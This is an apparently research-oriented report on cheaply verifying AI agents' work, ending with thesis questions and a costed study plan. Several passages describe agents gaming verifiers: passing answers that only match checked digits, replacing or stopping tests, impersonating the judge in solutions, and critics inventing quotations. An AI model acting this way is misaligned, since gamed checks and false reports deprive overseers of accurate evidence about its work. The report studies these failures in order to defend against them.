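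Moya and colleagues produced an extreme case with a small language model whose task was to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the rest were wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made this failure easy by including the mistake in 30% of the model's earlier fine-tuning examples.

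They then added audits to check whether accepted answers were correct. Their correction makes the mistakes found by audits less likely, but leaves out any part of the change that would slow the rise in acceptance. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of final answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. There was only one kind of mistake to find, so auditing a quarter may not be enough for an agent that can fail in many ways.

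Simply noticing serious hacking takes fewer labels. If 20% of accepted outputs are wrong, checking 14 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one error. A student who trains against a verifier could do this at every saved checkpoint.

### Making sure that the test applies pressure

An agent that doesn't exploit a verifier may have had no reason to. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, measure the incentive with a pressure ratio:

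pressure = average of (weight × verifier score) ÷ standard deviation of the task score

The agent designs small machine-learning systems and explains its choices. If it claims that a feature is important, the verifier removes the feature, retrains the system and checks whether accuracy falls. In the original set-up, the pressure on six data sets was only 0.007 to 0.089, so the absence of gaming is not evidence that the verifier can be trusted.

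This verifier has an obvious weakness because it averages over claims. An agent that makes eight claims, four of which hold up, can double its score by dropping the other four. When Lee and colleagues explained the scoring and told the agent to make fewer claims, it did. But it didn't discover this by itself, even when they raised the pressure above 40. They attribute this mainly to short runs and to feedback that never mentioned the number of claims, and do not count it as evidence that the verifier is robust.

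Letting the agent consult the verifier before submitting was more harmful. On four of six data sets, the agent made fewer claims and more of them passed, but its explanations became less faithful on new data. There were only three runs per condition, and the scoring method may exaggerate the decline, so these results suggest a risk but don't reliably measure its size. Anyone who reports that a verifier withstood optimisation should at least state the optimisation pressure, say whether the agent could query the verifier, and show what happens when the agent is told about a known flaw.

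### Repairing verifiers that agents can cheat

Developers can also look for a verifier's flaws and repair them before an agent exploits them. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks and found successful cheats on 22% of them. They then tested whether a weaker model could repair such verifiers well enough to resist stronger agents. Their method has four stages:

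1. A program moves the verifier into a separate environment and copies over only the files it needs to check, so the agent cannot alter the verifier.
2. A weak model acts as the attacker. It can read the verifier's code, which partly makes up for its lack of skill, and tries to earn full marks without doing the task.
3. When it succeeds, another copy of the model repairs the verifier.
4. The repair counts only if a reviewer finds that it has not changed the task, known correct solutions still pass, and a model can still solve the task from scratch.

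The attacker then tries again, for up to 15 rounds on one of the benchmarks. On one coding task, it first replaced the tests, then interfered with the tools they relied on, and later made the tests stop early, changing its method each time a repair blocked the previous one.

GPT-5.6-Luna repaired the verifiers for Terminal Bench and for SETA, a set of automatically generated command-line tasks. Terra, another model weaker than Claude Opus 5, repaired those for KernelBench, where agents speed up code for graphics processors. This table shows the results when Claude Opus 5 tried to cheat and when it tried to solve the tasks honestly.

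| Benchmark | Cheating succeeds, no help | Cheating succeeds, verifier's code visible | Honest attempts pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| KernelBench | 93.1% → 0.0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
| SETA | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |

The repairs work well against an agent that cannot see how its work will be checked, but most attacks still succeed when the agent can see this. Developers should therefore keep the verifier's code private and, even then, not rely on the verifier alone. The general pattern was the same when GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the attackers. Models stronger than all three attackers now exist, and they might find ways around the repairs.

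The loss of valid solutions on Terminal Bench is small, about six of 306 attempts, and could be chance. The loss on SETA is harder to attribute to chance, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%, or by about 37 of 465 attempts. Some of the lost passes may have been unintended shortcuts, because Zeng and colleagues counted every honest attempt that earned the reward without checking how it did so.

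The checks on each repair were essential. Without them, Opus 5's honest pass rate on Terminal Bench fell to 71.2%, while cheating with the code visible dropped only a little further, to 57.5%. A verifier that rejects everything cannot be cheated, so any report of a hardened verifier should include its false negative rate.

Repeated attacks also helped. When the code was visible, 63.1% of attacks still succeeded after the full loop, compared with 83.3% after collecting up to 15 successful attacks and then making one checked repair. Hiding the code from the weak attacker during hardening left 91.2% successful.

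### Checking work that the verifier could not do

Hardening finds flaws in a check that someone already knows how to write. A verifier that cannot do the task and has no answer key needs another source of evidence. According to Zhang, Dorner and colleagues proved in 2024 that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by at most half.

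Interactive proofs show that a weak checker can learn a lot by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two pens that look identical to her, and a friend says they are different colours. She holds them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the pens are identical, the friend can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly every time over 20 rounds is less than one in a million, so 20 right answers convince her that the pens are different colours.

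Debate uses a second expert to find the first expert's mistakes. Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 payments add up to a certain total, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must give a total for each half of the list. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals is wrong too, and Bob picks it. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After ten rounds they disagree about a single payment, which the judge can look up instead of checking all 1,024.

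Irving, Christiano and Amodei developed this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to short calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. An earlier theorem showed that a checker who questions one powerful but untrusted prover can settle the same questions.

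These theorems assume a precise question, a judge who decides the last small step correctly, and debaters who play perfectly. Bob must also be able to find the faulty half. He can do that with a list of payments, but Alice could build a long argument with a flaw that both know exists but neither can find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. A later protocol, prover–estimator debate, can avoid the problem if the honest debater knows how to answer the claims and the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny errors in estimated probabilities.

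Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate with real models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, the model wrote a solution as the solver, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes that favoured the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

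Without a critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept its gains. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. The lasting gains matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know to stop training at the peak.

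The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, it won almost every time with long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. They think debate training without such limits leads to judge hacking by default. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, but letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable.

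In early experiments, critics that were not trained alongside the solver brought no benefit, so adding a critic to a finished agent may achieve little. Kenton and colleagues cite another study in which debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This was also a weak test of whether the judge can check work beyond its own ability, because the judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself, not far below the trained solver. Separate results for the problems it could not solve would show more clearly whether debate extends what it can check.

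*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists what else debate would need for the much harder problem of overseeing superintelligent AI. Training would have to explore enough to find the winning arguments, researchers would have to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, and people would have to give good input. Hilton and colleagues argue that debate would then solve outer alignment, the problem of rewarding an AI for what people actually want.

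Experts disagree about whether such a programme can succeed. Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new organisation working on aligning superintelligence. In August 2026, he debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference. In *Transcript*, gustaf (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as expecting superalignment, the task of making superintelligent AI safe, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them; Irving signalled strong disagreement. Resolution hopes theory can show which kinds of method work and which fail, even without a complete proof of safety.

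Their dispute concerns systems far more capable than today's agents. For a flight booking or a software patch, a researcher can still find out whether the output is correct and hide that from the verifier. She could select tasks that the judge's model never solves, have a stronger agent produce correct and wrong outputs, and measure how often the judge accepts wrong outputs and rejects correct ones, with and without a critic. If the critic makes the judge reject correct outputs as often as wrong ones, it has made the judge reject more outputs without helping it tell them apart.

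## Choosing a thesis question and judging its practical value

A master's thesis takes about six months, and the prices and abilities of language models change a great deal in that time. A good question about cheap verification should therefore have an answer that still holds for newer models. The student should also be able to obtain trustworthy labels and answer the question within budget, and someone should have a use for the result.

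### What to ask of a question

Labels are the first thing to check, because no analysis can make up for wrong ones. A quick test is to label 20 runs in the first week, have a second person label the same runs, and count the disagreements. Automatic labels need as much care. *Grading the Graders* (2026) uses the term "silver ground truth" for a reference that a program produces by redoing a calculation, which confirms the calculation but not the answer. If an agent adds two fares correctly but one fare belongs to the wrong flight, redoing the sum will confirm the wrong total.

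The budget depends mostly on how many wrong outputs the study needs. With 100 wrong outputs, a student can measure a false positive rate of 10% to within about six percentage points. Good agents produce few wrong outputs, so spending on harder tasks is usually more effective than spending on more runs. *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, a shared document for newcomers to AI evaluation, allows one to four weeks for testing whether cheap evaluations predict expensive ones, and two to six months for extending the statistics of evaluation to agents. It also suggests about $100 per model for running one safety benchmark, which is too little for most agent studies.

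Results about cost can go out of date quickly. The price of a weak check on CRED, the economics-paper benchmark, fell about 90-fold in a year, or by half every eight weeks. At that rate, a student who spent six months halving the cost of such a check would find that falling prices alone had cut it by a factor of nine. Findings about how errors behave last longer, as do methods for measuring them, because other people can repeat the measurements on next year's models.

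Finally, someone should be ready to make a different decision depending on the result. It is more useful to ask a team whether it would stop reviewing certain cases if the false positive rate were below 3% than to ask whether it would like a better verifier. The answer also shows which mistakes the team can tolerate. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sets this goal for a verifier of proofs, where a is the false positive rate, b is the false negative rate and τ is a small tolerance:

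minimise a, subject to b ≤ τ

Such strictness is needed because false lemmas pile up when agents build on each other's results, and can ruin the whole run. A student who agrees on τ with the user in advance can't pick a flattering threshold afterwards.

### Six candidate questions

| Question | Hypothesis | Smallest convincing experiment | Baseline to beat | Main risk | What a negative result would teach |
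|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which steps deserve a check? | A check just before the agent submits its work gains more solved tasks than a check at a random step | About 2,700 coding tasks, each with both timings | Random timing, then SWE-Verifier's gate | The gain is too small to detect | Earlier steps matter as much as the last ones |
| When can a verifier's confidence replace human review? | A threshold set on one agent keeps errors below 5% of accepted outputs for the next agent | 300 labelled, accepted outputs from each of two newer agents | The verifier's stated confidence, plus a random audit | Labels cost thousands of dollars | How often users need new labels |
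| Do agent and verifier err together? | A verifier accepts at least 5 points more of its own family's wrong outputs than other verifiers do | Three model families as both agents and verifiers, with about 300 wrong runs | Choosing the most accurate verifier, whatever its family | The verifiers accept too few wrong runs to compare | Users can ignore family when they choose a verifier |
| How can users detect empty specifications? | Three deliberately wrong results expose at least half of the checks that accept wrong work | 300 everyday requests with model-written checks | A model that reads each check and looks for gaps | Most bad checks are incomplete, not empty | Effort should go into finding missing requirements |
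| Which evidence lets a person check fastest? | Evidence from an independent verifier cuts review time by a fifth without lowering the catch rate by 10 points | About 90 people who use both displays | The answer with links to its sources | Reviewers save time by trusting the display | Money should go into verifiers, not displays |
| Can a test predict a verifier's failure under training? | Exposure, measured before training, shows which verifiers an agent will exploit | 12 verifiers with natural flaws, three training runs each, and an exact program to score the results | The verifier's ordinary accuracy | The agent exploits none of them | Users have to audit throughout training |

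A student would struggle to answer the question about steps using SWE-bench Verified, though the question looks attractive because SWE-Verifier made checking much more efficient. SWE-Verifier's largest gain over no checking was 1.7 percentage points. If two versions of an agent get different results on 10% of tasks, a student would need about 2,700 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

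Replacing human review would save a lot of money, but the labels are expensive. At $10 a run, 300 outputs from each of two agents cost $6,000. Other researchers are working on closely related questions. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), for example, concerns the value of intervening in an agent's work.

Predicting failure under training suits a student with access to GPUs and some tolerance for risk. Lyu and colleagues' model exploited its judge within 300 steps only after they added empty answers to its fine-tuning data. A student who relies on flaws that arise naturally could finish 36 training runs with no exploit to predict.

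### The three strongest candidates

Detecting empty specifications takes the least work of the six questions. The student runs each model-written check on three results that should fail: the untouched database, an empty output and another task's result. She then tries more realistic wrong results, such as the right date on the wrong booking, to find out which checks accept bad work. She built all of these results herself, so she knows the right verdict for each.

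Suppose 60 of the 300 checks accept at least one wrong result, and the three simple tests expose 36 of those 60. That is 60%, with a 95% interval of 47% to 71%. This result would easily justify running the tests, since they take seconds, but it would not prove that they expose more than half of the bad checks.

The simple tests won't catch a check whose only fault is that it leaves something out. Monperrus, whose software research group at KTH in Stockholm advertised 50 thesis topics in November 2026, proposes a way to find such omissions. Several different agents each write a program from the same request, and another program looks for inputs on which those programs behave differently. A difference may mean that the request or its tests left something open, or that one agent made a mistake. The student would measure how often each is the case. The method can't detect a misreading that all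 the agents share, because their programs will then behave the same way.

That makes shared errors a good thesis question in its own right. Nearly every method that uses a second model relies on it making different mistakes from the first, and few users test whether it does. Strong tests can supply most of the labels, and the experiment can be worth repeating with each generation of models. The worked plan below is for a thesis on this question.

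Finding out which evidence lets people check answers fastest probably has the most practical value, since most deployed agents still depend on human reviewers. Each of the 90 participants would spend about an hour judging four wrong and four correct answers with each display, so paying them $25 an hour would cost $2,250. Finding participants who resemble real reviewers is harder, because members of the public can check an aquarium ticket price but not a patch to a database driver.

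Another of Monperrus's topics could supply the evidence for such a study. An observer in the operating system records every file, process and network connection, and a verifier compares that record with the agent's log to find actions that the agent left out or invented. A reviewer would then see evidence from a source other than the agent. It is unclear whether this helps people catch more errors, and HANSEL's small gain is a reason not to assume that it does.

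### What supervisors and funders ask for

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a funder's research agenda for 2026, includes several questions close to the six candidates. It asks which kinds of oversight withstand correlated errors across evaluators, how to build evaluations that stay valid when developers optimise against them, and which observable signals best predict later misbehaviour. It also asks which problems are hard to solve but easy to verify. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls for benchmarks on tasks where the expertise, cost or time required limits human evaluation.

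Broader reviews support the same conclusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats verification (assessing whether a system works as specified) as its own research area. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies, lists ten open problems, and identifies the "verifier tax" as its most important empirical finding. This term refers to the relationship between the safety of each action, success at the whole task, and the overhead of enforcement.

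A research agenda shows which questions people want answered, but a student may not be able to answer them. SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, lists a project on how to train, evaluate and trust AI systems that do conceptual or even philosophical reasoning. The question matters, but experts disagree about what good philosophy is, so most thesis students could not get trustworthy labels.

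Monperrus's topic on security agents has a better source of labels. The student could label an agent's report of a program flaw by running an exploit or by reading why the maintainers rejected the report. Because an agent may be right for the wrong reasons, or wrong but convincing, the student would look for the step at which its reasoning failed.

Advertised topics can also cite outdated baselines. Monperrus's topic on replaying failed runs with one step changed cites an accuracy of about 14% on the Who&When benchmark for model judges that look for the faulty step. AgentScope has since reached 22% to 38% on the same benchmark. A student should rerun the baseline with a current model before promising to beat it.

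### A worked project: do agents and verifiers err together?

Three models, each from a different company, serve as both agents and verifiers. Each agent attempts 350 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests determine which patches are correct. If the agents fail 30% of the time, there will be 315 wrong runs across the three agents. All three verifiers judge every wrong run without seeing the hidden tests.

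A verifier's leniency towards its own family is easy to confuse with leniency in general. In this made-up example, the figures are the shares of wrong runs that each verifier accepts:

| Wrong runs by | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C | Own family minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30% | 20% | 15% | 12.5 points |
| Agent B | 20% | 20% | 10% | 5 points |
| Agent C | 15% | 10% | 10% | −2.5 points |

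Verifier A seems to favour its own family strongly, and verifier C seems to be harder on its own, because A is lenient towards every model family and C is strict with every one. Averaging the last column cancels out these differences and gives 5 points, exactly the family effect built into this invented table.

If any two verifiers disagree on 20% of the wrong runs, 315 runs give a 95% interval of about ±4.3 points and an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect. The true interval will be somewhat wider because all three agents attempt the same tasks, so the student should resample whole tasks. At the prices in the costed example, an extra 6 points of false positives would cost $2,700 per 1,000 runs, so the study could easily miss an effect worth $1,000 over the same number of runs.

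The verifiers also judge 150 correct runs, 50 from each agent. If a verifier accepts more of its own family's runs, both correct and incorrect, raising the passing score for that family might solve the problem without changing the verifier.

Judging every wrong run but only a fifth of the correct ones saves money, although the student must reweight the results to estimate overall figures. A purely random sample works badly when defects are rare. In Jarmak's example, 2% of items are defects, so a random sample of 100 will contain about two, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

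People still need to check some of the labels, because tests can reject good patches. A run on which all three verifiers agree adds nothing to the differences in the last column, so a wrong label there matters little. If each pair disagrees on 20% of the wrong runs, the three will split on 30% of them, or about 95 runs. The student reviews those and 45 others chosen at random, without knowing which models produced or judged them. At 30 minutes each, this takes 70 hours. A second programmer relabels 40 of the reviewed runs, which takes another 20 hours.

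Model prices differ between companies, so this estimate assumes $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with repeated input at a fifth of the normal input price. A verdict takes about 50,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which costs 27.5 cents. An agent run of 46 steps takes about 1.15 million tokens of repeated input from its own history, 50,000 of new input and 15,000 of output, which costs about $1.80.

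| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot verdicts | 180 recorded runs × 3 verifiers = 540 calls | $150 |
| New agent runs | 350 tasks × 3 agents = 1,050 runs, or about 48,000 calls | $1,900 |
| Main verdicts | 465 runs × 3 verifiers + 300 repeats = 1,695 calls | $470 |
| Second programmer | 20 hours at $50 | $1,000 |
| Computers to run the tests | Allowance | $200 |
| Total | | $3,720 |

In the 300 repeats, each verifier judges 100 runs a second time, which shows how much of their disagreement is chance. A student with less money could use only recorded runs and spend about $1,800, but the agents in them would be older.

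The pilot takes the first month and uses recorded runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The verifiers judge 120 wrong runs and 60 correct ones, and the student spends 15 hours reviewing 30 of the wrong ones. She should stop if she overturns more than six of those 30 labels, because the tests are then too unreliable. She should also stop if fewer than 10 of the 120 wrong runs get past any verifier. The family effect could then hardly exceed 8 points and would probably be much smaller, so she could report it in a page of the thesis, but it wouldn't justify five more months of work.

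If the pilot fails, she will have lost a month and $150, and she can use the same tasks to study empty specifications instead. Models would write tests for each task, and she would run them on the untouched code and on a patch for a different task.

The plan has two weaknesses that a larger budget will not fix. Even strengthened tests miss the subtlest failures, where shared mistakes may be most common. The tasks are also public, so the verifiers may have memorized the published fixes, which would make them stricter than on new tasks. Both weaknesses would tend to hide a family effect, so a null result would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

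### Where cheaper checking would be worth most

Software has the clearest backlog of AI output waiting for review. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes of an engineer's time per finding, reviewing them came to $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and $36 to assess.

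Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. The project stopped paying for bug reports in February 2026 after a flood of invented ones. Reports are now mostly good, but each takes hours to days to assess, and better ones take longer. He thinks AI tools are great at finding bugs but still weak at determining whether a bug is a security risk. A verifier that only confirmed the bug exists would leave the maintainer with much of the work of assessing the report.

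Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft filtered thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six open source projects. A useful thesis could plant known flaws among the raw findings to measure how many real flaws such a filter discards.

Checking the fixes may be harder. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* reports a 1Password study in which AI fixes for complex flaws succeeded only 26% of the time. A critical review later found that some of the study's prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test, and that 86% of the patches blocked the supplied attack. The two percentages measure different things, since a patch can block one attack and still break the program. The 1Password researchers also argue that judging such a patch often takes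 as much understanding as writing a good one. If so, the baseline for a cheap verifier is a programmer writing her own patch instead of checking the AI's.

Demand in research is large, but only part of it is for this kind of tool. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists save nearly seven hours a week with AI. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, gives more figures from the survey. Of 637 researchers in the US and UK, 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of the work. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time verifying AI output. For someone in this group who saves seven hours a week, verification takes at least an hour and three quarters, so halving it would free 50 minutes or more.

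The backlog of hypotheses is weaker evidence of demand than the hours people spend verifying. Many of the hypotheses are waiting for laboratory experiments, which a verifier cannot speed up by reading an agent's trajectory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the validation gap as widening in most disciplines, partly for this reason. A thesis is more likely to help in mathematics, computer science and other fields where people can check hypotheses on a computer.

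Even there, the evidence may be missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. The need for expertise is another limit. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. Follow-ups include clarifications and revisions as well as checks, but the pattern suggests that much of the checking falls to the people whose labels would cost the most.

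This problem is extreme in legal work, where lawyers' high rates make a cheap verifier valuable but also expensive to test. Trivedy and colleagues' legal benchmark, for example, had no labels from lawyers. If two lawyers each reviewed 100 outputs, at one hour per output and $200 an hour, the labels would cost $40,000. A student with a law firm as a partner could do very useful work here, but others should probably choose another field.

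Web tasks are convenient to study because a test website can record the correct final state, but the practical value of verifying them varies. A traveller can check a new flight date in about a minute, which is worth about 40 cents at $25 an hour, so a verifier that makes 65 model calls may cost more than checking by hand. A company that changes thousands of bookings a day has more reason to use one, especially for payments that it cannot reverse.

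### Will better models make special verifiers pointless?

The main objection to this line of work is that the next general model may check agents' output well enough with a plain prompt. A lot of evidence supports this. Kwok and colleagues got their results with a general model and no extra training, and they argue that trained reward models often fail outside the fields they were trained on. Training SWE-Verifier added little accuracy over the untrained model, and the best general model on CRED now finds nearly every planted error.

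The objection seems right against a thesis whose only product is a more accurate verifier. There is still some accuracy to gain, but less than it may appear. Kwok and colleagues found that the Terminal-Bench leaderboard as a whole contains a correct attempt at 98.9% of the tasks, about 12 points more than their system solved. More than half of that gap comes from the leaderboard's larger pool of attempts.

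The objection has less force against questions of measurement. A better agent makes fewer errors, but somebody still has to find and recognise them. A better model can help with the search, but measuring its error rate still requires outside evidence. Verifier designers want this kind of work too. For Agent-as-a-Verifier, Sun and colleagues call for comparisons with equal computing budgets, tests on failures chosen to be difficult, and ways to run more checks where they matter most.

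Calibration has not kept up with accuracy either, as the poor confidence scores on CRED showed. Google DeepMind considers calibrating confidence in open-ended scientific reasoning an unsolved problem.

Better models could make independent checks harder to get if the agent and its checkers come from the same few systems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones.

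A student can also keep a new model release from making the project outdated by keeping her runs, labels and scripts reusable. In the worked project, judging all 465 runs with a newly released model would take one call each and cost about $130 in total. She could do this in the week before handing in the thesis and report whether the family effect still held.
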